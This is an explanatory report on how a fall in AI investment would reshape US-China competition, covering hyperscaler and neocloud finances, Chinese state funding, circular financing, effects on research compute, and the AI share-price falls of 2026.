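# How an AI investment downturn would reshape competition between states

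## What would an AI investment downturn be, and how could it affect states?

An AI investment downturn is a large and lasting fall in AI companies' share prices, in the finance available to them, or in their capital spending on data centres, chips, power supply and other lasting assets. By December 2026 AI share prices had dropped sharply more than once, but capital spending was still growing. The possibility of a downturn concerns governments as well as investors because the United States relies on private companies to develop AI, which its officials regard as a source of economic and military power, and China, its main rival, has included AI in its state economic plans.

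Most AI investment comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that build most AI data centres. They supply compute (the computing capacity for training and running AI models) to their own researchers and to outside frontier labs. A frontier lab is a company or unit that trains the most capable models; OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known independent ones. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and then rent them out. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts the hyperscalers' combined capital spending. The credit rating agency also expects the six largest hyperscalers to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning they would spend more than their businesses bring in and have to cover the difference by borrowing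 or drawing on savings.

### Four things that can fall

People who talk about an AI bubble bursting often confuse four quantities that can move separately. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about profits many years away. Indices that track them include the S&P 500 in New York and the STAR50 in Shanghai, which consists largely of chip and AI companies. Access to finance is a company's ability to borrow or sell new shares, and the cost of doing so. Capital spending is the money the company puts into buildings and equipment. Revenue is what customers pay for AI products now.

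Share prices can fall while capital spending holds up. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though they later regained part of it. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, still expected the financing needs of the AI build-out to grow in 2027, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. When a share loses value, its owner bears the loss and the company's bank balance stays the same. A hyperscaler that pays for construction with cloud and advertising income, supplemented by bonds, can therefore keep building. Its managers may also want to, because an S&P analyst cited by Monitor Daily found that management teams considered underinvestment a greater strategic risk than overcapacity.

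Shareholders still bear the cost if the investment fails. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford University, illustrated this with round numbers in a discussion published by Hendrix (2025) as *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* If a company spends $400 billion and gets back $50 billion, its owners lose the other $350 billion and the share price has to adjust, whether the money came from earnings or loans. But the source of the money does affect whether the company survives. A company that spent its own earnings is poorer, while one that borrowed may default. *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, published by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in January 2026, makes a similar distinction between an "equity" scenario, in which investor sentiment changes and share prices drop, and a "hybrid" scenario, in which debt makes the crash worse. The negative cash flow that S&P Global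 Ratings expects moves the hyperscalers some way toward the hybrid scenario, since a company that needs to borrow every year depends on lenders' continued willingness to lend.

### What could set one off, and why the cause matters

In July 2026 the Bank of England said that for investors' bets on AI to pay off, AI would have to be widely and profitably adopted, infrastructure would have to be built effectively, and finance would have to be easy to obtain, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). A downturn could begin if any of these conditions failed or if the technology itself stalled.

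Weak demand is the trigger official bodies discuss most. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations and that disappointing news about adoption could turn the market. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI for work daily and that most firms that have adopted AI have not reorganised their work around it, as The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* reports. Low daily use also leaves room to grow, so the finding is better evidence of how much growth investors are counting on than of whether demand is failing. The trigger could be quite small. The rating agency Moody's, in a report summarised by ThinkAdvisor (2026), named as possible triggers a weak earnings report from one AI giant, or growing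 doubt that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic will generate significant cash.

Credit could also become more expensive or scarcer while demand stays strong. Central banks raised interest rates during 2026 to contain inflation, and the OECD noted that higher rates raise the cost of corporate investment and could slow the AI rollout. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank of England's observation that some private credit funds (lenders outside the banking system) have become more selective about data-centre deals. The Bank added that trouble at one firm can change the terms for similar projects.

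AI investment also faces political risks, because data centres need land, electricity and local consent. Economists in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect data centre expansion to raise utility costs, create few jobs and meet local pushback. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, counts a loss of public trust among the risks to AI investment, alongside overvalued returns and late profits, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

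A stall in AI capability would be a different kind of trigger. An influential scenario in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, starts from the view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were reaching a plateau, with rising training costs producing ever smaller improvements. That plateau did not occur in 2026. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that frontier capabilities had kept growing since July, notably in AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, also cited rapid improvement in AI models when he warned about cyberattacks. A stall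 may still happen, but at the end of 2026 there is better evidence for the other three triggers.

The cause of a downturn matters to states at least as much as its size. Suppose a government believes that the next generation of models would give its intelligence services a decisive advantage. If AI capability stalls, that advantage shrinks for every country, because those behind can catch up and nobody has much reason to pay for a lead. If lenders pull back while the technology keeps improving, the advantage is as valuable as before, but there is less money to pursue it. The government then has a reason to fund the work itself, and to worry about a rival that can still afford it. Two downturns with identical falls in share prices could therefore have opposite effects on racing pressure, the incentive to develop AI faster, or with less care, because a rival may get there first.

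Weak demand falls between these cases. It means that businesses will not pay enough for AI, but that is poor evidence of what a defence ministry would pay. Political limits are local, so a county in Virginia that refuses a data centre does not slow construction in China.

### The commercial race and competition between states

"AI race" can mean the commercial race, in which firms compete for customers, capital and staff, or interstate competition, in which governments compete for power, security and economic position through AI. When OpenAI loses a customer to Anthropic, it falls back in the commercial race, but the United States loses no ground to other states because both companies are American.

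A firm's interests can also conflict with its government's. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, earns more if it can sell to China, but the US government has limited those sales through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, a decision that Chatham House thought could easily change. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, argues that market forces sometimes reinforce a state's technological ambitions and sometimes clash with them.

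How closely the contests overlap depends on the country. Caixin Global (2026) contrasts American AI, where private investors seek revenue and rising valuations, with Chinese AI, where government and industrial capital serve state plans. The American government nonetheless presents AI as a contest between nations. Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* reports that the government's AI action plan describes a race with a single winner, and that officials argue dominance brings economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

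A fall in the markets can affect governments in several ways, most directly by reducing the money for research. Private capital spending pays for the compute that frontier labs use to train their models, so a cut slows their work unless somebody else pays. A cut can also change how much countries invest relative to each other. A managing director at S&P Global Ratings said in October 2026 that China's AI investment was at most a fifth of America's, according to World Journal's *AI投資泡沫疑慮升 標普信評：中國科技企業信用展望大致穩定*. If it were exactly a fifth, and American spending halved while Chinese spending stayed the same, America would go from investing five times as much as China each year to two and a half times as much.

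A downturn would also reduce growth and tax revenue. The rating agency Fitch estimated that investment in information technology directly added 1.4 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk*. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenario in which a sharp fall in AI investment drags down asset prices and cuts global output by 1.1% by 2028, and US output by 1.8%. An IMF official thought even this was unlikely to cause a global recession. Fitch's own scenario is worse for the United States. American shares lose 35% in six months and the country enters a recession, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. In either scenario, governments would collect less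 tax just as they faced calls to spend more, and the Bank of England notes that rising public debt has already reduced their capacity to respond to shocks.

Bargaining power is harder to measure. A government that controls exports of AI chips has more of it when chips are scarce. In a chip glut, when supply is well above what buyers want at current prices, a licence to buy chips is worth less. Dependence on a supplier also gives that supplier's government influence. Chatham House argues that switching costs multiply with each layer of a foreign system a country adopts, so suppliers that keep selling cheaply through a downturn could gain influence that outlasts it.

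Armed forces and intelligence agencies have a narrower interest in AI investment. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to expand military uses of AI. These firms' models exist largely because investors and commercial customers paid to develop them. If that funding shrank, the Pentagon would have to pay more of the cost or accept slower progress.

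Prestige is the vaguest of the routes, but governments seem to care about it. S&P Global, the rating agency's parent company, notes that technological advances have historically brought influence over ideas and culture as well as commercial and military strength. The failure of a famous American lab would presumably make it harder for Washington to present its market-led approach as a model for other countries, even if the lab's researchers and chips moved to another American company.

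### How likely is it?

Official bodies are worried about an AI investment downturn, but they have mostly avoided estimating how likely one is. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank is describing what would follow a shock, and the report's summary gives no probability for the shock itself. The Bank also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after the autumn's falls, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

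S&P Global Ratings comes closer to a forecast. The Tribune's *US-China AI race could face financial setbacks, mass layoffs* reported in November 2026 that the agency, in a report on the US-China contest, had ranked a potential "AI bubble burst" among the most likely risks of the next three years, along with mass layoffs, insufficient funding, wasted investment and AI attacks on humans. This ranking is relative to other risks, so it does not mean that S&P thinks a burst is more likely than not, and it gives no date within the three years.

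The IMF and OECD figures estimate the effects of hypothetical scenarios. The OECD estimates that a stock market slump, higher risk premia (the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets) and high energy prices would together cut global growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports that Scarpetta said this scenario was not a prediction for the coming year.

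Cummings argued more bluntly in November 2025 that the evidence made a bubble much more likely than not. Two months later, Oliver Wyman told banks to focus on what would happen if the bubble burst rather than on whether it would. Investment has grown considerably since then, which counts against predictions of an early collapse but doesn't settle whether the spending will earn an adequate return.

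### What forecasters expect to follow

Forecasts of what a downturn would do to competition between states fall into six groups:

- Governments will mount a state rescue, using public money, guarantees, purchases or share buying to keep AI firms or the whole sector from failing; China already has a "national team" of state-backed investors that buy shares to support the market.
- Big technology companies will buy weakened start-ups at a discount, as Moody's suggests, and governments will adopt the survivors as national champions, the firms they favour as the country's representatives in an industry.
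- Advanced AI work will move toward governments, because labs short of commercial income will pursue the defence and national security contracts that Chatham House describes.
- China will gain on the United States, either by selling cheap models where American firms have retreated, as Chatham House expects, or because its investment aims at practical uses in industry and leaves it less exposed, as Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.
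- A chip glut will lead Washington to loosen export controls so that American chip companies can find buyers abroad, although Chatham House thinks the United States may impose new controls instead.
- Racing pressure will ease, because firms and governments will have less money to race with and less faith in the prize.

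## Who pays for advanced AI, and what would be cut first?

All six forecasts assume that a downturn would leave less money for AI. The size of the drop and who would lose funding depend on where the money comes from.

### American money

The largest source of money for advanced AI is the cash that hyperscalers earn from cloud services, advertising, software and retail. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to put more than $720 billion into capital spending in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet together generated $542.9 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of the year and had $556.9 billion of capital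 spending. Spending exceeded operating cash for the first time in figures that go back to 2011, though operating cash could still have covered about 97% of the spending.

These hyperscalers have already made the easiest saving by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Alphabet and Meta bought back nothing. A year ago, a hyperscaler short of money could have stopped buying its own shares and kept building. Most no longer have that option, so if money ran short they would have to cut dividends, draw on their cash reserves or build less.

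The combined figures also hide large differences between companies. In the third quarter, Microsoft had about $18.6 billion left after capital spending, while Amazon was short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Microsoft's surplus was larger because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Alphabet's deficit overstates the strain from data centres because it includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of unsold chips it had designed.

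Hyperscalers cover the shortfall with bonds and, more recently, new shares. The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle together borrowed $108 billion in 2025, over three times their average for the previous nine years, according to 凤凰网's *纳指暴跌，白宫急了* (2026). Meta announced in October 2026 that it would sell up to $95 billion of shares, and Alphabet had earlier enlarged its share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

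Private credit funds projects that companies would rather keep off their balance sheets. In October, for example, an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo agreed to buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, for total principal payments of about $40 billion. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2026), points out that private lenders invest money from pension plans, life insurers and retirement accounts, so losses would reach ordinary savers.

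Neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrow on harder terms. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Some of its debt is unsecured, so lenders have no claim on particular assets if the company fails. Other loans are secured by the chips and by the income from a named customer's contract. In November, the company was negotiating a secured loan of this kind at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds.

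Independent frontier labs raise money mostly by selling shares. Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Foreign investors matter more to the labs than to the hyperscalers. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, and SoftBank of Japan were among the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

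Direct federal funding is tiny compared with private spending. The four Pentagon contracts of 2025 were capped at $200 million each, together about 0.1% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The government helps more through the tax system, which since 2025 has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

### Chinese money

China's platform companies also pay for data centres out of their existing businesses, but they have much less to spend. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

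The Chinese state supplies money in several ways, including guidance funds and direct bank lending. Government bodies start guidance funds with public money and use them to attract other investors. The third phase of the national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, partly from state-owned banks. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised to provide 1 trillion yuan over five years to AI companies and their suppliers. These figures are pledges and fund sizes, so they are a poor measure of how much money has reached laboratories.

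*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that 80% of the competition for Chinese industrial support takes place at the local level. The support usually goes to whole sectors, so many firms enter and competition erodes their profits. It can also end abruptly. About a third of supported industries get help for only one year, while about a quarter get it for more than a decade. CSIS argues that this uncertainty raises firms' cost of capital and leads investors to undervalue subsidised companies. So although state support makes Chinese firms less dependent on private investors, it also makes the firms less attractive to them.

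Chinese AI and chip companies also raise money in Shanghai and Hong Kong. CSIS counts 114 Hong Kong IPOs that raised $37.2 billion across all industries, well under half of what Meta alone plans to raise. It also reports that 286 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, are listed in the United States. A fall in the New York market would lower the price at which those companies could sell new shares, even if nothing had gone wrong in China.

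### Circular financing

Some of the money in American AI comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Ramzanali notes that suppliers have long lent to customers, but that buying shares in them on this scale seems to be new.

The best-known financing loop involves Nvidia, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to data-centre deals with Oracle worth more than $300 billion, and Oracle planned to fill the buildings with Nvidia chips. Much of the announced money had not yet been paid.

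A hypothetical example shows why investors worry. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the company's chips. The chip company now reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares that it values at $10 billion, though it spent only $3 billion making the chips. If investors later decide that the lab is worth half as much, the chip company loses $5 billion on those shares. The same loss of confidence could prevent the lab from raising more money, in which case the chip company would lose the lab's orders at the same time.

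Changes in the value of shareholdings already affect the profits of Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon (2026) recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025, and its profit fell a year later partly because it had no such gains. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because its shareholdings lost value, while its cloud revenue more than doubled.

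Investment from their own suppliers matters much less for hyperscalers than for labs. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may buy up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares, but that is less than 4% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, so their withdrawal would have little effect on Meta. A lab whose investors are also its chip and cloud suppliers is more vulnerable, because whatever hurts the suppliers also limits the lab's next round of funding.

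In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) argue that a small number of firms already own the chips, data centres and leading models, and that circular deals may concentrate the market further. They also argue that the government loses leverage over any company that becomes too big to fail. This matters for competition between states because nearly every company in these deals is American, and one failure could weaken several of the firms Washington relies on.

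### Which money would stop first

These funding sources have never all failed at once, so any ranking of which would be cut first has to be based on how each one works and on the strains of autumn 2026. The times below are rough judgements.

| Source | Likely time before it shrinks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New shares and unsecured bonds of weaker firms | Days to weeks | Investors can refuse any new issue |
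| Private credit and bank loans for new data centres | Weeks to months | Lenders can reject new projects but have to honour most signed agreements |
| Suppliers' investment in customers | A few months | Suppliers may invest more at first to protect sales, then stop when their own profits fall |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | Months, and probably only in part | Investors ask for higher yields before they refuse altogether |
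| Gulf and other state-backed foreign capital | Months to years | Decisions depend on oil income and diplomacy as well as returns |
| Chinese local government support | About a year | Budgets are annual, and many programmes are short |
| Operating cash of hyperscalers and Chinese platforms | A year or more | Most of it comes from customers outside AI |
| Chinese state banks and national funds | Years | They follow political targets |

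It is hard to say how early U.S. federal funding would be cut, since Congress could either reduce or increase it in a crisis. Chinese share listings, like other share sales, would likely be among the first sources to shrink, although Chinese regulators can slow or speed up approvals.

Events in 2026 fit the upper half of the table. Lenders were separating strong borrowers from weak ones well before any crash. CoreWeave's finance chief said in November that the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at parent level through 2027 at current yields. In July S&P cut the credit rating of Oracle, which sits between the neoclouds and the richest hyperscalers, to one step above junk. By October 8 the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record 2.61% of the amount insured. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that at least one bank sold part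 of a loan for a New Mexico data centre linked to Oracle at less than 90% of its face value. Amazon, by contrast, raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter.

Signed loan agreements would soften the first months of a downturn. At the end of March 2026, one group of lenders had committed $8.5 billion to a CoreWeave subsidiary, which had drawn only $1.3 billion and could draw the rest until June 2027. But the lenders attached conditions, such as limits tied to the price of the equipment and to expected income.

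### Two companies in a closed credit market

If nobody would lend to them or buy their new shares, a hyperscaler such as Amazon would be affected very differently from a neocloud such as CoreWeave.

In the year to September 2026, Amazon generated $168.3 billion of operating cash and spent a net $210.7 billion on property and equipment, a gap of $42.4 billion. If it could raise no outside money and left its savings alone, it would have to cut that spending by 20%, to $168.3 billion. That would still be 45% more than the $115.9 billion it spent the year before, when few people thought it was underinvesting in AI.

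A downturn would probably reduce operating cash too, since some of Amazon's cloud customers are AI companies that rely on investors' money. If operating cash fell by a fifth, to about $135 billion, Amazon would have to cut capital spending by 36%. It would still spend more than it did in the year to September 2025.

In the third quarter, Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion, against $42.4 billion of operating cash. Amazon would have had to cut capital spending by 44% to live within that quarter's cash, though this somewhat overstates the shortfall because retailers earn much of their cash at the end of the year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capital spending in 2027 to be "meaningfully more" than the $220 billion planned for 2026, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

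CoreWeave's debt looks manageable at first. In its first-quarter filing, CoreWeave (2026) reported $98.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, and expected to earn 36% of it, about $35.6 billion, within two years. Over the same period it had to repay roughly $12.7 billion of principal, assuming its 2028 repayments are spread evenly. Interest at that quarter's rate would add $3.9 billion, bringing debt service to about $16.6 billion, or 47% of the revenue expected in those two years. In the third quarter the company kept about 62% of revenue after running costs, before interest and depreciation. At that margin, $35.6 billion would leave $22 billion, enough to cover the debt service.

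CoreWeave is paid under its contracts only if it delivers, and it has to build much of the capacity first. Its debt has nearly doubled since March. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $2.26 billion, and interest of $846 million. That leaves $1.41 billion, or $5.6 billion over a full year at that rate. The company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. Without outside money, it would have to cut that by about 85%, and the $5.65 billion of principal that the March schedule assigned to 2027 would use up the rest.

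Rising revenue and customer prepayments would help CoreWeave. It expects revenue to reach an annual rate of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of December, up from about $15 billion in the third quarter, although it also expects interest costs to rise to around $1.1 billion a quarter. It expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits by early 2027. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its 2027 spending, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). But CoreWeave would then rely less on lenders and more on customers and suppliers, who would be under pressure in the same downturn. One customer accounted for 45% of its revenue in the first quarter.

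If credit markets closed, Amazon would build data centres more slowly and CoreWeave would almost stop building them. Neither company would have any reason to switch off the data centres it already runs, because their revenue pays its bills.

### Would research slow, or mainly construction?

Ramzanali expects hyperscalers in a bust to halt data-centre construction, especially at sites they do not own, and then to lay off workers and pause research spending. It makes sense to cut construction first because it takes most of the money and managers can cancel sites that are still only planned. But some spending is hard to stop. Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, and companies usually have to pay to break long leases.

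A construction freeze would also take time to affect researchers. CoreWeave doubled its active power capacity between January and September 2026, and it would keep that capacity even if it never built another data centre. The lack of new data centres would affect labs more in 2028 than in 2027.

The effect on research then depends on how labs divide their compute between training the models they release, running experiments and serving users. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. The labs have many more users now, so the share spent on serving them has probably grown.

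In a downturn, a lab would have to choose between serving users, which brings in revenue, and running experiments, which bring in none that year. A lab with 100 units of compute might use 70 for research and 30 for users, close to the 2024 split. If it lost 30 units and protected its users, research would drop from 70 units to 40, a fall of 43%. If it had started with 40 for research and 60 for users, the same loss would cut research by 75%. A compute shortage could therefore cut research by a larger share at labs that are more commercially successful.

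If customers leave, the chips that were serving them become available, and a lab that can still pay for those chips could use them to run more experiments. A credit shock while demand stays strong doesn't free up chips this way, so it is worse for research than a slump in demand of the same financial size, at least until the lost revenue limits what the lab can spend.

The best argument that progress would survive a spending cut is that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that get more ability from the same amount of computation. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the frontier lab Anthropic, made this claim about recent capability growth in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced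 the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan said public estimates had typically been too high.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost around $210 million. This assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, so the run would need about 69 million chip-hours. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for more than 350 such runs. If final training runs were the only cost that mattered, several American companies and some Chinese ones could still afford to train frontier models even in a severe downturn.

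Epoch AI's researchers have measured the same trend from outside the labs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, a training run that costs $600 million today would cost $100 million next year and about $17 million the year after, so a lab with a frozen budget would still improve quickly.

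But researchers find new methods through experiments, which need compute, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance gains than better algorithms had, which fits poorly with Kaplan's account, though the paper covers models only up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain from algorithms came from changes that help large models far more than small ones. A lab that could afford only small experiments might miss such improvements or fail to recognise their value.

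AI systems may eventually do more of this research at lower cost, but in autumn 2026 they could not yet replace human researchers. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

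These findings suggest that progress would slow after a cut rather than stop suddenly. If a shortage of experiments halved the number of doublings per year, a sixfold yearly gain would become a gain of about 2.4 times. That would be a serious loss to a lab in the commercial race, but models would still improve every year.

The damage would also be uneven. Google and Meta can pay their researchers out of advertising income. Independent labs have less to fall back on. In March 2026, Ramzanali cited OpenAI projections of negative cash flow until 2030. A lab in that position has to keep persuading investors to fund it, and its experiments are among the few large costs it can cut quickly. Anthropic has more time because of the money from its flotation. In China, labs inside Alibaba or Tencent can also draw on their parent company's income, while start-ups depend on new investors or a government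 patron.

### Would the survivors get cheap compute?

A bust could leave chips and data centres without paying users, and surviving companies could rent them at a discount. If rents halved, a lab could lose half its research budget and still run the same experiments. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on November 2 that cash-rich companies were waiting to step in when weaker ones got into trouble, according to 凤凰网. He meant to reassure investors, and his remark is probably reassuring for the companies that survive.

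At the end of 2026 there was no sign of bargains on chip rentals. CoreWeave reported that rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. If credit dried up while demand was this strong, lenders could seize a failed neocloud's chips and keep renting them out at a good price. The chips would change owners, but labs would pay about as much as before to use them. Rents would fall sharply only if demand fell too, or if far more new chips arrived than buyers wanted.

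Cheap chips also lose their usefulness fairly quickly. CoreWeave says that the coding company Cognition got 4.8 times as much output from Nvidia's newest systems as from the previous generation. This is a supplier's figure for one customer, but a gap close to that size means old chips need more electricity and space for the same work. Where power is scarce, a lab might prefer to pay for new chips even if old ones were almost free. Buildings and grid connections keep their value for longer, so a buyer with money for new equipment would gain most from buying a failed data centre.

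Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue to fund AI research that companies drop. Universities and small firms could then use compute that might otherwise go to the largest companies. The government would still have to buy the sites from their creditors and pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips while its tax revenue was falling.

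## What did the market falls of 2026 change?

The second half of 2026 partly tests the forecasts. AI share prices fell sharply in China from July and in the United States from October. By early December there was enough evidence to check roughly whether finance, capital spending and revenue had also fallen.

### China's fall, July to November

Chinese shares had been rising for two years, since the government promised economic stimulus, and the rally peaked in June and July. At its highest, the STAR50 index traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). State-backed investors sold shares during the rally to restrain the market, but many small investors kept buying, some because they thought the state was on their side. Chen Wensheng, a business owner on the island of Hainan, felt confident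 about the robot maker Unitree because state-backed funds owned part of it. Unitree's shares halved between their August listing and late October.

Selling began in July, and China's STAR50 technology index lost about 17% in one week as investors who had bought with borrowed money sold at the fastest pace since the crash of 2015–16. The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026) attributes the selling to high chip valuations and to investors moving money into the upcoming listing of the memory-chip maker CXMT. On July 20 a record 13.8 billion yuan flowed into the largest fund that tracks the STAR50. Traders suspected the money came from the "national team" of state-backed investors, and the index rose 11% the next day. China's big insurers also promised to buy more shares.

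The recovery didn't last. By late October the STAR50 was about 40% below its peak and had lost some $480 billion of market value. AsiaOne found no obvious trigger, though traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment in data centres. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, lost roughly 60%, partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban, so competition between states contributed to their fall.

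The STAR50's price-to-earnings ratio dropped from nearly 250 to around 100, a larger percentage fall than in the index's price. If both peaked at about the same time, the companies' earnings must have grown by roughly half as the index fell. The fall therefore looks more like investors rejecting an extreme valuation than an industry losing its customers.

The state bought more heavily in November. On November 20 investors put 90 billion yuan (about $13.5 billion) into nine exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) that the national team is known to use, beating the record of 87 billion yuan set in April 2025. According to The Business Times' *China’s record state fund rescue masks deepening investor gloom*, the national team bought mostly late in the day, which propped up the headline indices but did little for other shares. An index of small companies lost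 14% that week. On November 22 regulators relaxed the rules on buying shares with borrowed money, but the CSI 300, which tracks large companies, still fell on Monday morning.

On November 27 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a rare midday statement promising further support. It was the first such statement to use the term "national team", according to Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* (2026). The STAR50 jumped more than 15% that afternoon, but an index that gains 15% after falling 40% is still 31% below where it started.

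### America's fall, October to December

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6 and had fallen about 6% by late October. Then Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their quarterly results, and on October 29 the four together lost about $900 billion in market value. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to their spending on AI, which had pushed three of the four into negative cash flow.

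In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. These three states account for more than 40% of planned new American data centres, according to CBN's *US Stock Markets Plunge by Trillions as Data Center Fears Grow*. Gina Hinojosa, the winner in Texas, had promised a temporary moratorium on new data centres. In a CNN poll cited by Scripps News' *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash*, Texas voters opposed data centres in their own communities by 75% to 25%. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since the tariff announcements of April 2025.

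The election was probably only part of the reason for the falls. Investors knew the result on November 4, and the Dow Jones index rose 3% that day, although shares in chip companies and neoclouds were already falling. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* notes that AI shares had been swinging for months on fears that expensive borrowing would slow construction. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Scripps News that the election "sped up the reset". Her account fits the timing better than that of President Trump, who blamed only the voters.

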